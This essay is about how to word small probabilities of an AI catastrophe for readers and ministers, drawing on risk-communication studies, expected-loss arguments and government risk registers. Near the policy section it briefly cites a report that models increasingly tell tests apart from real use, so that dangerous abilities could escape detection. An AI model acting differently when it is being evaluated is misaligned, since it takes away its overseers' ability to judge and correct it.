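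Describing a risk in words alone misleads people most when the event is rare. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment that compared words alone with words plus numbers. People who saw only words thought the side effects were more likely and estimated their probabilities less accurately, and the difference was larger for rarer side effects.

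Many organisations still prefer words. According to *Verbal probabilities*, this is mainly because a number can look more precise than the knowledge behind it. This is a fair worry about AI forecasts, but replacing 2% with "unlikely" leaves readers to supply their own estimate, which will probably be higher. The same paper notes that people's reading of a vague term also shifts with how severe or memorable the outcome is, so they may take "unlikely" to mean one probability for rain and another for a billion deaths.

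"Could", which is common in headlines about AI, is even vaguer. "AI could kill a tenth of humanity" is true whether the chance is 50% or one in a billion.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can suggest the same odds but affect readers differently. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that compared negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability".

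"Unlikely" turns a reader's attention to why something won't happen. When people chose between two endings for "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", 91% picked a reason against a flood, such as that the area is far from the river. Only 21% did when the sentence used "there is a small possibility" instead. Yet people translated all the phrases into similar numbers, mostly between 15% and 20%.

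It also affects what readers think of the science. In one experiment, 802 British people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about global warming of 3 °C:

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 | 75% |
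| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 | 79% |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 | 39% |

Another experiment tested the phrases in newspaper headlines. Readers who saw "unlikely" again thought that fewer scientists would agree. They also thought the evidence was weaker when the headline was about rising temperatures, but for a headline about rainfall, the difference in their ratings of the evidence could have been due to chance.

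A possible explanation from Juanchich and colleagues is that people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who has just been too confident. People also use it for outcomes beyond anything in the data. When asked to pick an "unlikely" rise in sea level, about 60% of participants chose one that none of the climate models had produced.

Juanchich and colleagues therefore recommend positive terms for low-probability events that the evidence supports, and would keep "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely ignore. This advice is useful for reporting on AI, but neither "unlikely" nor "a small probability" conveys a chance near 2%. Participants took the phrases to mean between 15% and 24%, which is seven to twelve times the panel's estimate.

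Raising perceived agreement is also a doubtful goal when experts disagree as much as they do about AI. A phrase that makes readers think 59 experts in 100 endorse a figure, rather than 42, may give them a less accurate picture. Wording also had little or no effect on perceived agreement when the projected warming was greater than participants expected. The death of a tenth of humanity is presumably more than most readers expect too, so writing "a small probability" might do little to raise perceived agreement about it.

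The evidence on whether wording affects concern is mixed. The four wordings in the table caused about the same level of concern, but in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

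A writer who wants both a word and a number should put the number first. The food safety guidance describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". When the word came first, people tended to associate the phrase with outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it, much as they did with the word alone. The tendency disappeared when the number came first. "A 2% chance, which most people would call low" is therefore safer than "a low chance (2%)".

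### Percentages, frequencies and "1 in X"

The format of a number can affect how large a risk seems. In the summer of 2020, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues tested ways of telling people in Britain how likely they were to die if they caught COVID-19. The risks ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. The same risk seemed larger as a number of people out of 10,000 than as a percentage, though the effects in the study were generally small (*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 2021).

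A frequency such as "200 in 10,000", and perhaps "1 in 50", may therefore alarm readers slightly more than "2%". No format seems to be neutral. Freeman and colleagues recommend using mainly percentages and adding the number out of 10,000 for balance. "2%, or 1 in 50" is a shorter way to give the panel's estimate in two formats.

Choosing which probability to report may matter more than choosing its format. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they had the probability of winds above that speed, and it mattered much less whether this was a percentage or a frequency. People deciding on precautions against an AI catastrophe should likewise get the chance of the catastrophe, such as 2%. "A 98% chance of avoiding disaster" is equivalent, but readers have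 to subtract to get the number they need, and it draws their attention to the disaster not happening.

Frequencies also need a group to refer to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" for leaving out the group and the period. It prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". Doctors can count those people, but an AI catastrophe has no such group because there is only one world. Readers who see "2 in 100" may think that two people in every hundred will die, when the panel's forecast is a 2% chance that more than ten in every hundred will die. Some writers use "2 out of 100 possible futures", but this sounds as if somebody had counted the futures. "A 1 in 50 chance that…" avoids both problems.

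When an article contains several small probabilities, they should share a denominator. The AIRO project's forecasts for the next year, 2030, 2050 and 2100 are 1 in 10,000, 1 in 213, 1 in 17 and 1 in 8 when written as "1 in X", and readers have to remember that a smaller X means a greater risk. Out of 10,000, they are 1, 47, 600 and 1,230, which are easier to compare. Rounding also helps, because nobody can know the risk in 2100 to a tenth of a percentage point. "About 12%" is more honest than AIRO's 12.3%.

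Differences between small probabilities are easy to exaggerate or play down. During the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that this is substantial agreement or hardly any, depending on the measure. The gap more than halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. A headline such as "Rapid progress makes AI catastrophe five times as likely" gives only the ratio, and readers also need the two figures, 1% and 5%.

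Breaking a total into parts can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster reaches 2% by adding 1% for an engineered disease, 0.6% for loss of control and 0.4% for war. Readers who see all three small numbers may think the total is lower than 2%. Psychologists call this the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. The total still belongs next to the parts, since some readers will add them incorrectly.

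### How 5% became 1 in 15 million

Evidence about formats comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, recruited online. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking specialists.

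Then the institute went back to the same group and asked differently. It first showed people ten examples of events with known probabilities, including:

- 1 in 2: a fair coin lands tails.
- 1 in 300,000: lightning kills a given person at some point in their life.
- 1 in 10,000,000: a random newborn becomes president of the United States.

Participants then had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their medians collapsed:

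| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", after examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 2% chance of extinction means more than 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. The first risk would justify enormous spending on prevention and the second almost none.

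The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so its survey can't show how much each contributed. In *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people about rare hazards using different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the answers, even when people could see the probabilities of other risks for comparison. Seeing those probabilities also reduced gross overestimates of rare events. The format and the examples therefore probably both mattered in the tournament survey, but Persoskie and Downs don't report a comparison with percentages that would let us divide the 600,000 between the two.

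One possible reason for the format's effect is that "1 in 50" feels like a bigger risk than "2%". Someone who wants to express a faint worry as "1 in X" would then have to choose a larger X.

The institute also found direct evidence that the examples affected people's answers. When it repeated the question without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, they have no particular number in mind and choose the bottom of whatever scale they are given, which is around 1% or 2% when the answer is a percentage and one in many millions when the examples include odds that small. Lina Khan's "optimistic" 15% may have been the same sort of answer.

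We can't conclude that the public really believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 30 million. Researchers can check which answer format brings people closer to the true figure for deaths by lightning, but they can't do this for extinction. A list of very rare events could make people's answers too low, just as a percentage scale could keep them too high.

We don't know whether experts' answers would collapse as well. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the second method on superforecasters or specialists, and nobody seems to have published a repetition since. The effect would probably be smaller, because many specialists already have a figure in mind and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But it could still be serious, since even a thousandth of the 600,000-fold drop would turn experts' 2% into 1 in 30,000.

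Karger described another project, led by the researcher Pavel Atanasov, that tests different ways of asking for estimates, using questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods give more accurate answers for rare events. Karger warned that these results might not hold up.

Reporters should treat polls of the public's p(doom) with care. A single percentage means little unless readers know how the question was worded and what form the answers took. Changes over time and differences between groups are more informative, provided everyone answered in the same format. Pollsters could ask people whether they think an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than a few familiar events, and check whether the replies agree with the percentages.

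### Comparing the risk with something familiar

Most people find small probabilities hard to judge without something to compare them with. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people to judge the risk from a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. People who saw different figures gave similar ratings, though the highest probability was a hundred times the lowest. The ratings began to reflect these differences only when the researchers added detailed comparisons with car accidents in more and less dangerous conditions, and a single comparison without that detail made little difference.

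A comparison with car accidents, such as "an AI catastrophe by 2050 is twice as likely as dying in a car crash", would be misleading. An American motorist in the 1970s had about a 1 in 100 chance of dying on the road over fifty years of driving. That is one person's chance of dying, while the 2% is the chance of an event that kills hundreds of millions of people, over a different period. If that event killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the average person's chance of dying in it would be 0.1 × 2%, or 1 in 500, a fifth of the motorist's risk.

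Drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack has a probability of 1 in 52, or about 2%, and the comparison doesn't involve deaths. Its drawback is that the odds of drawing a card are known exactly, while nobody knows the real odds of an AI catastrophe. A writer who uses it should add that the experts' figures are guesses.

Freeman and colleagues found that people considered comparisons with other risks less helpful than descriptions of people at higher or lower risk of the same harm, such as patients of different ages. They also warn that comparing very different dangers can seem manipulative. For AI, the nearest equivalent to such descriptions is to compare forecasts of the same catastrophe from different groups or under different conditions, such as the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress.

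### One year or a lifetime

The same danger looks larger when its probability is given for a longer period. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein put the chance of death on a single car trip at about 1 in 3.5 million. Few people would wear a seat belt for a risk that small. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. People who read the lifetime figures were more favourable to seat belts than people who read the single-trip figures.

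Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher similarly found that people saw more danger from floods when the figure covered a long period, such as 30 years, than when it covered one year (*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, 2006). A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years, so both figures are correct.

The panel's 2% can be made to look larger or smaller in the same way. If the risk is constant from the end of 2026, it comes to 0.084% a year, or about 1 in 1,200. Over 80 years, roughly the lifetime of a child born now, the same rate gives 6.5%, or about 1 in 15. An activist could quote the lifetime figure and a lobbyist the annual one, both with correct arithmetic.

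A constant rate is a poor model for AI in general, but it happens to fit this panel fairly well. It implies about 0.3% by 2030 and 6% by 2100, compared with the experts' medians of 0.3% and 5%.

It is usually best to give the forecaster's own figure for the period that the reader's decision covers. For a law that parliament will review in 2030, that is the panel's 0.3%. For a treaty meant to last for generations, the 5% by 2100 is more relevant. An article for general readers can give both.

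### What admitting doubt does to trust

Many experts fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit how uncertain they are. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings:

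| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it or in the writers. The verbal statement that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust in both. A second experiment confirmed the loss of trust in the number but found no loss of trust in the source. The verbal statement probably reduces trust more because it sets no limits, so readers can imagine an error of any size.

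This is encouraging, but there is reason to expect readers to respond less well to AI forecasts. The range for unemployment was only about 5% above and below the main figure, and the widest in the second experiment was about 10%. The answers of AIRO's four models for 2050 differed by a factor of five. We can't infer how readers would react to such a wide spread from how they react to a narrow range around an official statistic.

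The other reason is that unemployed people can be counted, whereas the AI estimate is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths given as a range trusted scientists in general less than those who saw a single number. Other studies have found no effect on trust, or mixed effects. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants across several studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

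*Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that giving people calibrated probabilities in weather forecasts improved their decisions and increased their trust. But anyone can check the next day whether it rained, and forecasters of AI catastrophe can't earn trust that way.

The 2% is a judgement that might be wrong by a large factor, so it would be fine for readers to lose some trust in it. A reader who trusts it as much as an unemployment figure has misunderstood it. The writer should try to keep the reader's trust in the person reporting the number. The first of these experiments suggests that giving a range can do this, since the range raised doubts about the number but didn't change trust in the writers.

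Adding a word such as "about" to a probability doesn't tell readers that it rests on judgement. "About 2%" tells them that the figure is rounded, and explaining its basis takes another sentence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes experiments in which words such as "estimated" and "around" had no effect on trust in a number or its source. Readers may skip these words.

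### When to give a range, a scenario or no figure

A range is useful when several people have estimated the same event, but the writer must explain what it contains. "Between 0.5% and 8%" could mean the middle half of the experts' answers, the lowest and highest answers, or one forecaster's uncertainty about her own estimate. Readers who know about opinion polls may take it for a margin of error and assume that the true value almost certainly lies inside it. It may not, because all the experts could be wrong in the same direction. "Half of the experts gave answers between 0.5% and 8%" is longer but makes clear that the range describes opinions, not a measurement. The middle half is usually a better choice than the full range, which a single extreme answer can stretch to 99%.

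Scenarios work better when one condition explains much of the uncertainty. For the panel, that condition is the speed of AI progress up to 2030, and readers who see "1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid" know what to watch. Because a reader may remember only the 5%, the writer should give the overall estimate in the same sentence and define "rapid". Scenarios without probabilities can also help officials plan, provided nobody mistakes a detailed story for a forecast.

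Sometimes it is better to leave the number out. If someone on a podcast put "doom" at 20% without saying what they meant by it or when it might happen, and can't be reached for an explanation, readers will learn more from the speaker's reasons than from the figure. An article about how a model behaved in a safety test doesn't need a p(doom) in its last paragraph. When the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate the risk, one camp's number shouldn't appear in the headline as if the matter were settled.

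A writer who leaves out the number should not replace it with an adjective. "A remote risk" and "a serious possibility" are also estimates, and they are harder to check than a number. The sentence "She thinks AI could escape human control but declined to say how likely this is" adds nothing to what she said.

### The same 2% in twelve versions

The right-hand column below is partly inference, since nobody has tested these sentences on readers. In each sentence, "a catastrophe" means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. The figures for the middle half of the answers are invented.

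| Version | What readers are likely to think |
|---|---|
| "A catastrophe by 2050 is unlikely." | The chance is perhaps 20%, but it probably won't happen, and experts may disagree. |
| "There is a small probability of a catastrophe by 2050." | The chance is perhaps 15%, and there are ways it could happen. |
| "AI could cause a catastrophe by 2050." | Almost anything, depending on what they thought before. |
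| "There is a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050." | The risk is small, and someone has worked it out. |
| "There is a 1 in 50 chance of a catastrophe by 2050." | The risk is small, but perhaps a little larger than "2%" suggests. |
| "The risk of a catastrophe by 2050 is 2 in 100." | The risk is small, or two people in every hundred will die. |
| "There is a 98% chance of no catastrophe by 2050." | We are safe. |
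| "The chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,200 a year." | This can wait. |
| "A catastrophe by 2050 is about as likely as drawing the ace of spades." | The risk is small but real, and the odds are as well known as those of a card game. |
| "Experts say 2% by 2050, but it could be higher or lower." | The experts don't really know, and the number isn't worth much. |
| "The median expert said 2% by 2050, and half gave answers between 0.5% and 8%." | Most experts think the risk is low, but they differ a good deal. |
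| "The median expert said 2% by 2050, with 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid." | The risk is low but depends on how fast AI improves. |

For most articles, combining rows is better than using any single one: "The median expert on a 2026 panel gave a 2% chance, or 1 in 50, that AI will directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The figure was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. These are personal judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against."

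## Setting the size of the loss beside its probability in policy writing

A minister reading a policy memo has to make a decision, whereas a newspaper reader can finish an article about a 2% risk without acting on it. A memo that reports only the most likely outcome can mislead the minister even if every sentence in it is true.

Suppose an official sums up the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel for a minister: "Experts think AI will probably cause a major accident or attack by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. They think a global catastrophe is very unlikely." The summary fairly reflects the experts' medians, 62% and 2%. The panel most often expected the smaller disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so the minister will probably spend her budget on protecting power grids and computer networks. That may be the right choice,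 but she will have made it without being told how large the loss from a global catastrophe would be.

### Multiplying the two numbers

With a tenth of humanity at about 800 million people, probability times loss gives these expected costs:

0.02 × 800,000,000 = 16,000,000 lives

0.62 × 50 = 31 lives

By this measure the unlikely event is about half a million times worse than the likely one. Both results use the smallest loss that counts, so the true expected losses should be higher. The figure of 31 expected deaths is less reliable, because the smaller disaster need not kill anybody. If it caused only $100 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $62 billion and no deaths. A government that would pay $10 million to save one life (an illustrative figure) would treat that loss as equal to 6,200 deaths. The 16 million expected deaths from the unlikely event would still be about 2,600 times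 as many.

If the panel is right, there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people and a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens. A memo should never say that experts expect AI to kill 16 million people, because that figure is an expected loss (2% of 800 million) rather than a forecast.

The probability is the weakest input, so the memo's author should see what happens when it is ten times lower or higher. The last two columns below are for an invented safety programme that costs $500 billion and removes 1% of the risk:

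| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6 million lives | 16,000 | $31 million |
| 2% | 16 million lives | 160,000 | $3.1 million |
| 20% | 160 million lives | 1.6 million | $310,000 |

The catastrophe ranks as the worse of the two disasters unless its probability falls to about 1 in 26 million, where its expected loss would be 31 lives. But the decision about the programme depends heavily on the probability estimate. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme is well worth the money if the chance of catastrophe is 2% and a waste of money if it is 0.2%, and both estimates are well within the range of informed opinion.

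The 1% is also a guess, and probably a worse one. Call the chance of the catastrophe p and the share of it that the programme removes r. The programme breaks even when

p × r × 800 million × $10 million = $500 billion

which gives p × r = 0.00625%. If the programme removes 1% of the risk, the catastrophe must have a probability of at least 0.625%. If it removes only 0.1%, the figure is 6.25%. A memo that gives this threshold lets a minister who distrusts the panel put in her own numbers.

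She may also want to know whose lives the memo's estimate includes. If a catastrophe with a 2% probability would kill a tenth of a country's 70 million people, the expected loss is 140,000 of its residents, less than a hundredth of the global figure.

### The case for letting the tail lead

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is ordinary risk management. Emergency rooms and criminal courts, for example, both set their standard of proof according to which mistake is worse. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts let some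 guilty people go in order to convict few innocent ones.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and argued for hours against launching. NASA officials were appalled by their advice, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. NASA engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that they thought the risk was around 1 in 100.

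Price thinks that people who dismiss the extinction risk from AI must meet a much higher standard of proof than people who take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. The panel's 2% is 200,000 times that limit.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a more mathematical argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), based on how fast the probability falls as the loss grows. With a thin tail, as in the distribution of people's heights, extreme values are so rare that they hardly affect the average. With a fat tail, the probability falls more slowly. If each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only ten times less likely, then losses between 1,000 and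 10,000 lives add as much to the expected total as losses between 100 and 1,000, and the same is true of each larger range. If the probability falls even more slowly, the largest losses add the most.

The panel's two medians imply a very fat tail. Between 50 deaths and 800 million, the loss grows 16 million-fold but the probability falls only 31-fold, or by a factor of about 1.6 for each tenfold increase in deaths. This shows why the average harm from AI depends almost entirely on the worst cases, although two medians don't give a full distribution.

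Weitzman thought climate change had a fat tail because scientists had so little data on extreme warming. If they don't know how wide the range of possible outcomes is, they can't confidently rule out the far end. He combined this with the standard economic assumption that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected harm then has no limit either, and society should be willing to give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He didn't take the infinity literally, and accepted that a usable answer required some cap on the loss. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap and the shape of the tail, which we know least about. A cost-benefit analysis that concentrates on the middle of the range can therefore look precise but miss most of what matters.

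### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He objected that the theorem holds only under special assumptions, which have the absurd implication that people would give up almost anything to avoid an extremely small chance of ruin. In practice, people accept a small risk of death when they cross roads, and governments spend only modest sums watching for asteroids.

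This is a good objection to assuming an infinite loss, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't need that assumption. If a memo covers only people alive today, the loss can't exceed 8 billion lives, and a 2% chance of losing a tenth of them is still an expected loss of 16 million.

Nordhaus's other objection is harder to answer. In his model of the climate and the economy, a catastrophe required strong warming, severe damage from each degree, and governments that went on doing nothing as the evidence came in. If governments can learn and change course, it makes sense to start with moderate measures and tighten them if the news gets worse.

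Whether this works for AI depends on getting a warning in time. Some members of the panel expect smaller disasters to prompt protective laws. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. It adds that major laws usually take years to pass, while the best systems improve from month to month. A memo that recommends waiting should therefore name the warning it relies on and state how long a response would take.

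### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, expected loss can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks you for $10 and says he will use secret powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If you think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, that still comes to 1,000 expected deaths, so you should apparently pay. If you become more sceptical, he can threaten more people.

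Price calls this a reasonable point, and thinks any practical response must depend on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he says it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are nowhere near tiny. He is right about the 2%, because most people would take a 2% chance of dying in an operation seriously.

The problem can come back in two ways, though. First, the probability that matters for a decision is how much a policy reduces the risk, which can be tiny even if the risk is large. A grant to one small research group might lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or by nothing. Second, the loss grows if the author counts future generations. With a trillion future people, that one-in-a-billion reduction is worth 1,000 lives, and the author can raise that number just by assuming a longer future. It's safer to give the figure for people alive today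 first and put any allowance for future generations in a separate sentence.

Opponents of a pause in AI development can also argue from a small chance of a huge loss. They can claim that a pause might leave a careless rival in control of the world, or delay cures for diseases that kill millions. These claims may be as good as the claim about an AI catastrophe, so a memo that multiplies probability by size of loss for inaction has to do the same for action. If its writer can't defend a number for either, the calculation shouldn't decide the matter.

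### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a weakness of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a scientific report gives the probability of a disaster, it really gives the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

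Suppose the report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens. Adding the chance of disaster if the argument is sound brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

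One in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or its calculations contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, since both would have to be flawed for the conclusion to lose its support.

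They developed the idea while thinking about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for such a disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

For AI, this mainly affects confident sceptics. Suppose someone argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, but admits a 5% chance that her argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. Her overall estimate should be about 1 in 2,000, which still means 400,000 expected deaths. The same reasoning is also a problem for Price's limit. If no argument is reliable enough to establish a risk of 1 in 10 million, nobody could show that a new technology with a conceivable route to extinction meets the limit. The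 limit can be a reason to investigate a danger, but it hardly works as a condition for permission.

Argument error could move an estimate of 2% up or down. With an even chance that the panel's reasoning is unsound, the overall estimate falls to about 1% if the true figure would then be 0.1%, and rises to 6% if it would be 10%. Ord and colleagues say that their correction raises the result only when the original estimate is extremely low, and that at around 10% it makes almost no difference if the error term is small. A campaigner therefore can't cite them to show that the 2% is too low.

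### The UK's register and its worst cases

Governments have long written about rare disasters, and their formats are a useful guide to what a memo should contain. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July, is the public version of an official assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It places each acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

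The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These cover the next two years for malicious acts, because those threats change quickly, and the next five years for all other risks. The impact levels run from "minor" to "catastrophic" and cover harm to people, the economy, essential services and four other areas. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is rated catastrophic in impact, with a likelihood of 5–25%.

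A grid like this makes it hard to see a probability without also seeing the loss, which the minister's memo left out. It works less well at the extremes. A 1 in 600 risk and a 1 in a billion risk share the lowest band. The top impact level has no ceiling, so "catastrophic" covers a national power cut and, presumably, the death of a tenth of humanity. A reader who multiplied likelihood by impact from the grid would badly underestimate the largest disasters.

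Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have excluded "highly unlikely extremes". The percentage is the chance of that scenario happening at least once in the period, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains. Excluding the extremes is sensible when deciding how many ambulances or vaccine doses to keep ready, since planning for the worst imaginable flood would use up the budget for other risks. But it leaves out the part of the tail that Weitzman thought might matter most. A memo that uses this method should state what it excludes and why.

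The panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 would put an AI catastrophe in the second-lowest likelihood band and the highest impact level. The register doesn't place it there because the government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses those separately. When asked in Parliament whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said in February 2026 that the government keeps all risks under review and that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The July edition kept that classification, though officials must now show how AI could worsen acute risks such as cyberattacks.

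The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, gives none of its 26 risks a score, on the grounds that probabilistic methods work less well for lasting, system-wide problems. Its entry on AI covers bias, job losses, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the possible design of biological weapons, but not loss of control. Leaving out scores works for a slow change in the job market but much less well for a sudden catastrophe, where the lack of a score doesn't show that officials think the risk is negligible.

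### American intelligence and its probability words

US intelligence analysts have to follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director approved it again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive ties seven pairs of terms to ranges of probability. The lowest pair, "almost no chance" or "remote", means 1–5%, and the next, "very unlikely" or "highly improbable", means 5–20%.

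An analyst who followed the scale would have to say that there is "almost no chance" of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Few readers would guess that this means an expected loss of 16 million lives. The 0.3% for 2030 is too low to be on the scale. "Very unlikely" can mean 2% in an IPCC report, but not on this scale. Anyone who takes a probability term from an official document should also copy the number that goes with it.

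The directive's other rules are more helpful. Analysts must examine alternatives to their main judgement when "low probability events could produce high-impact results", and name the signs that would make those alternatives more or less likely. They must also state their confidence in the evidence and the likelihood of the event in separate sentences. "There is a 2% chance. We have low confidence in that figure" is much clearer than "We assess with low confidence that the risk is remote", which readers could interpret in several ways. The directive doesn't mention AI, but these rules all apply to AI risks.

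A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the scale. The analyst proposes four broader categories, arguing that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That may be true of elections and peace deals, but for catastrophes the scale needs finer divisions at the bottom, where 4% is forty times 0.1%.

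### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control. They describe it as a risk with uncertain likelihood "but potentially extreme severity", and say that AI systems at the time of writing lacked the abilities to cause it. They also think managing it could take a lot of preparation. Governments therefore face what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

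Bengio and colleagues don't recommend particular policies, but some of the practices they describe offer a partial solution. In an "if-then" commitment, a developer agrees in advance on the safeguards it will add if a model proves to have a particular dangerous ability. The developer can then put off the expense until there is evidence of the ability, having already decided what to do. This only works if tests can detect the ability, and they say that experts don't yet know where to set the thresholds for loss of control.

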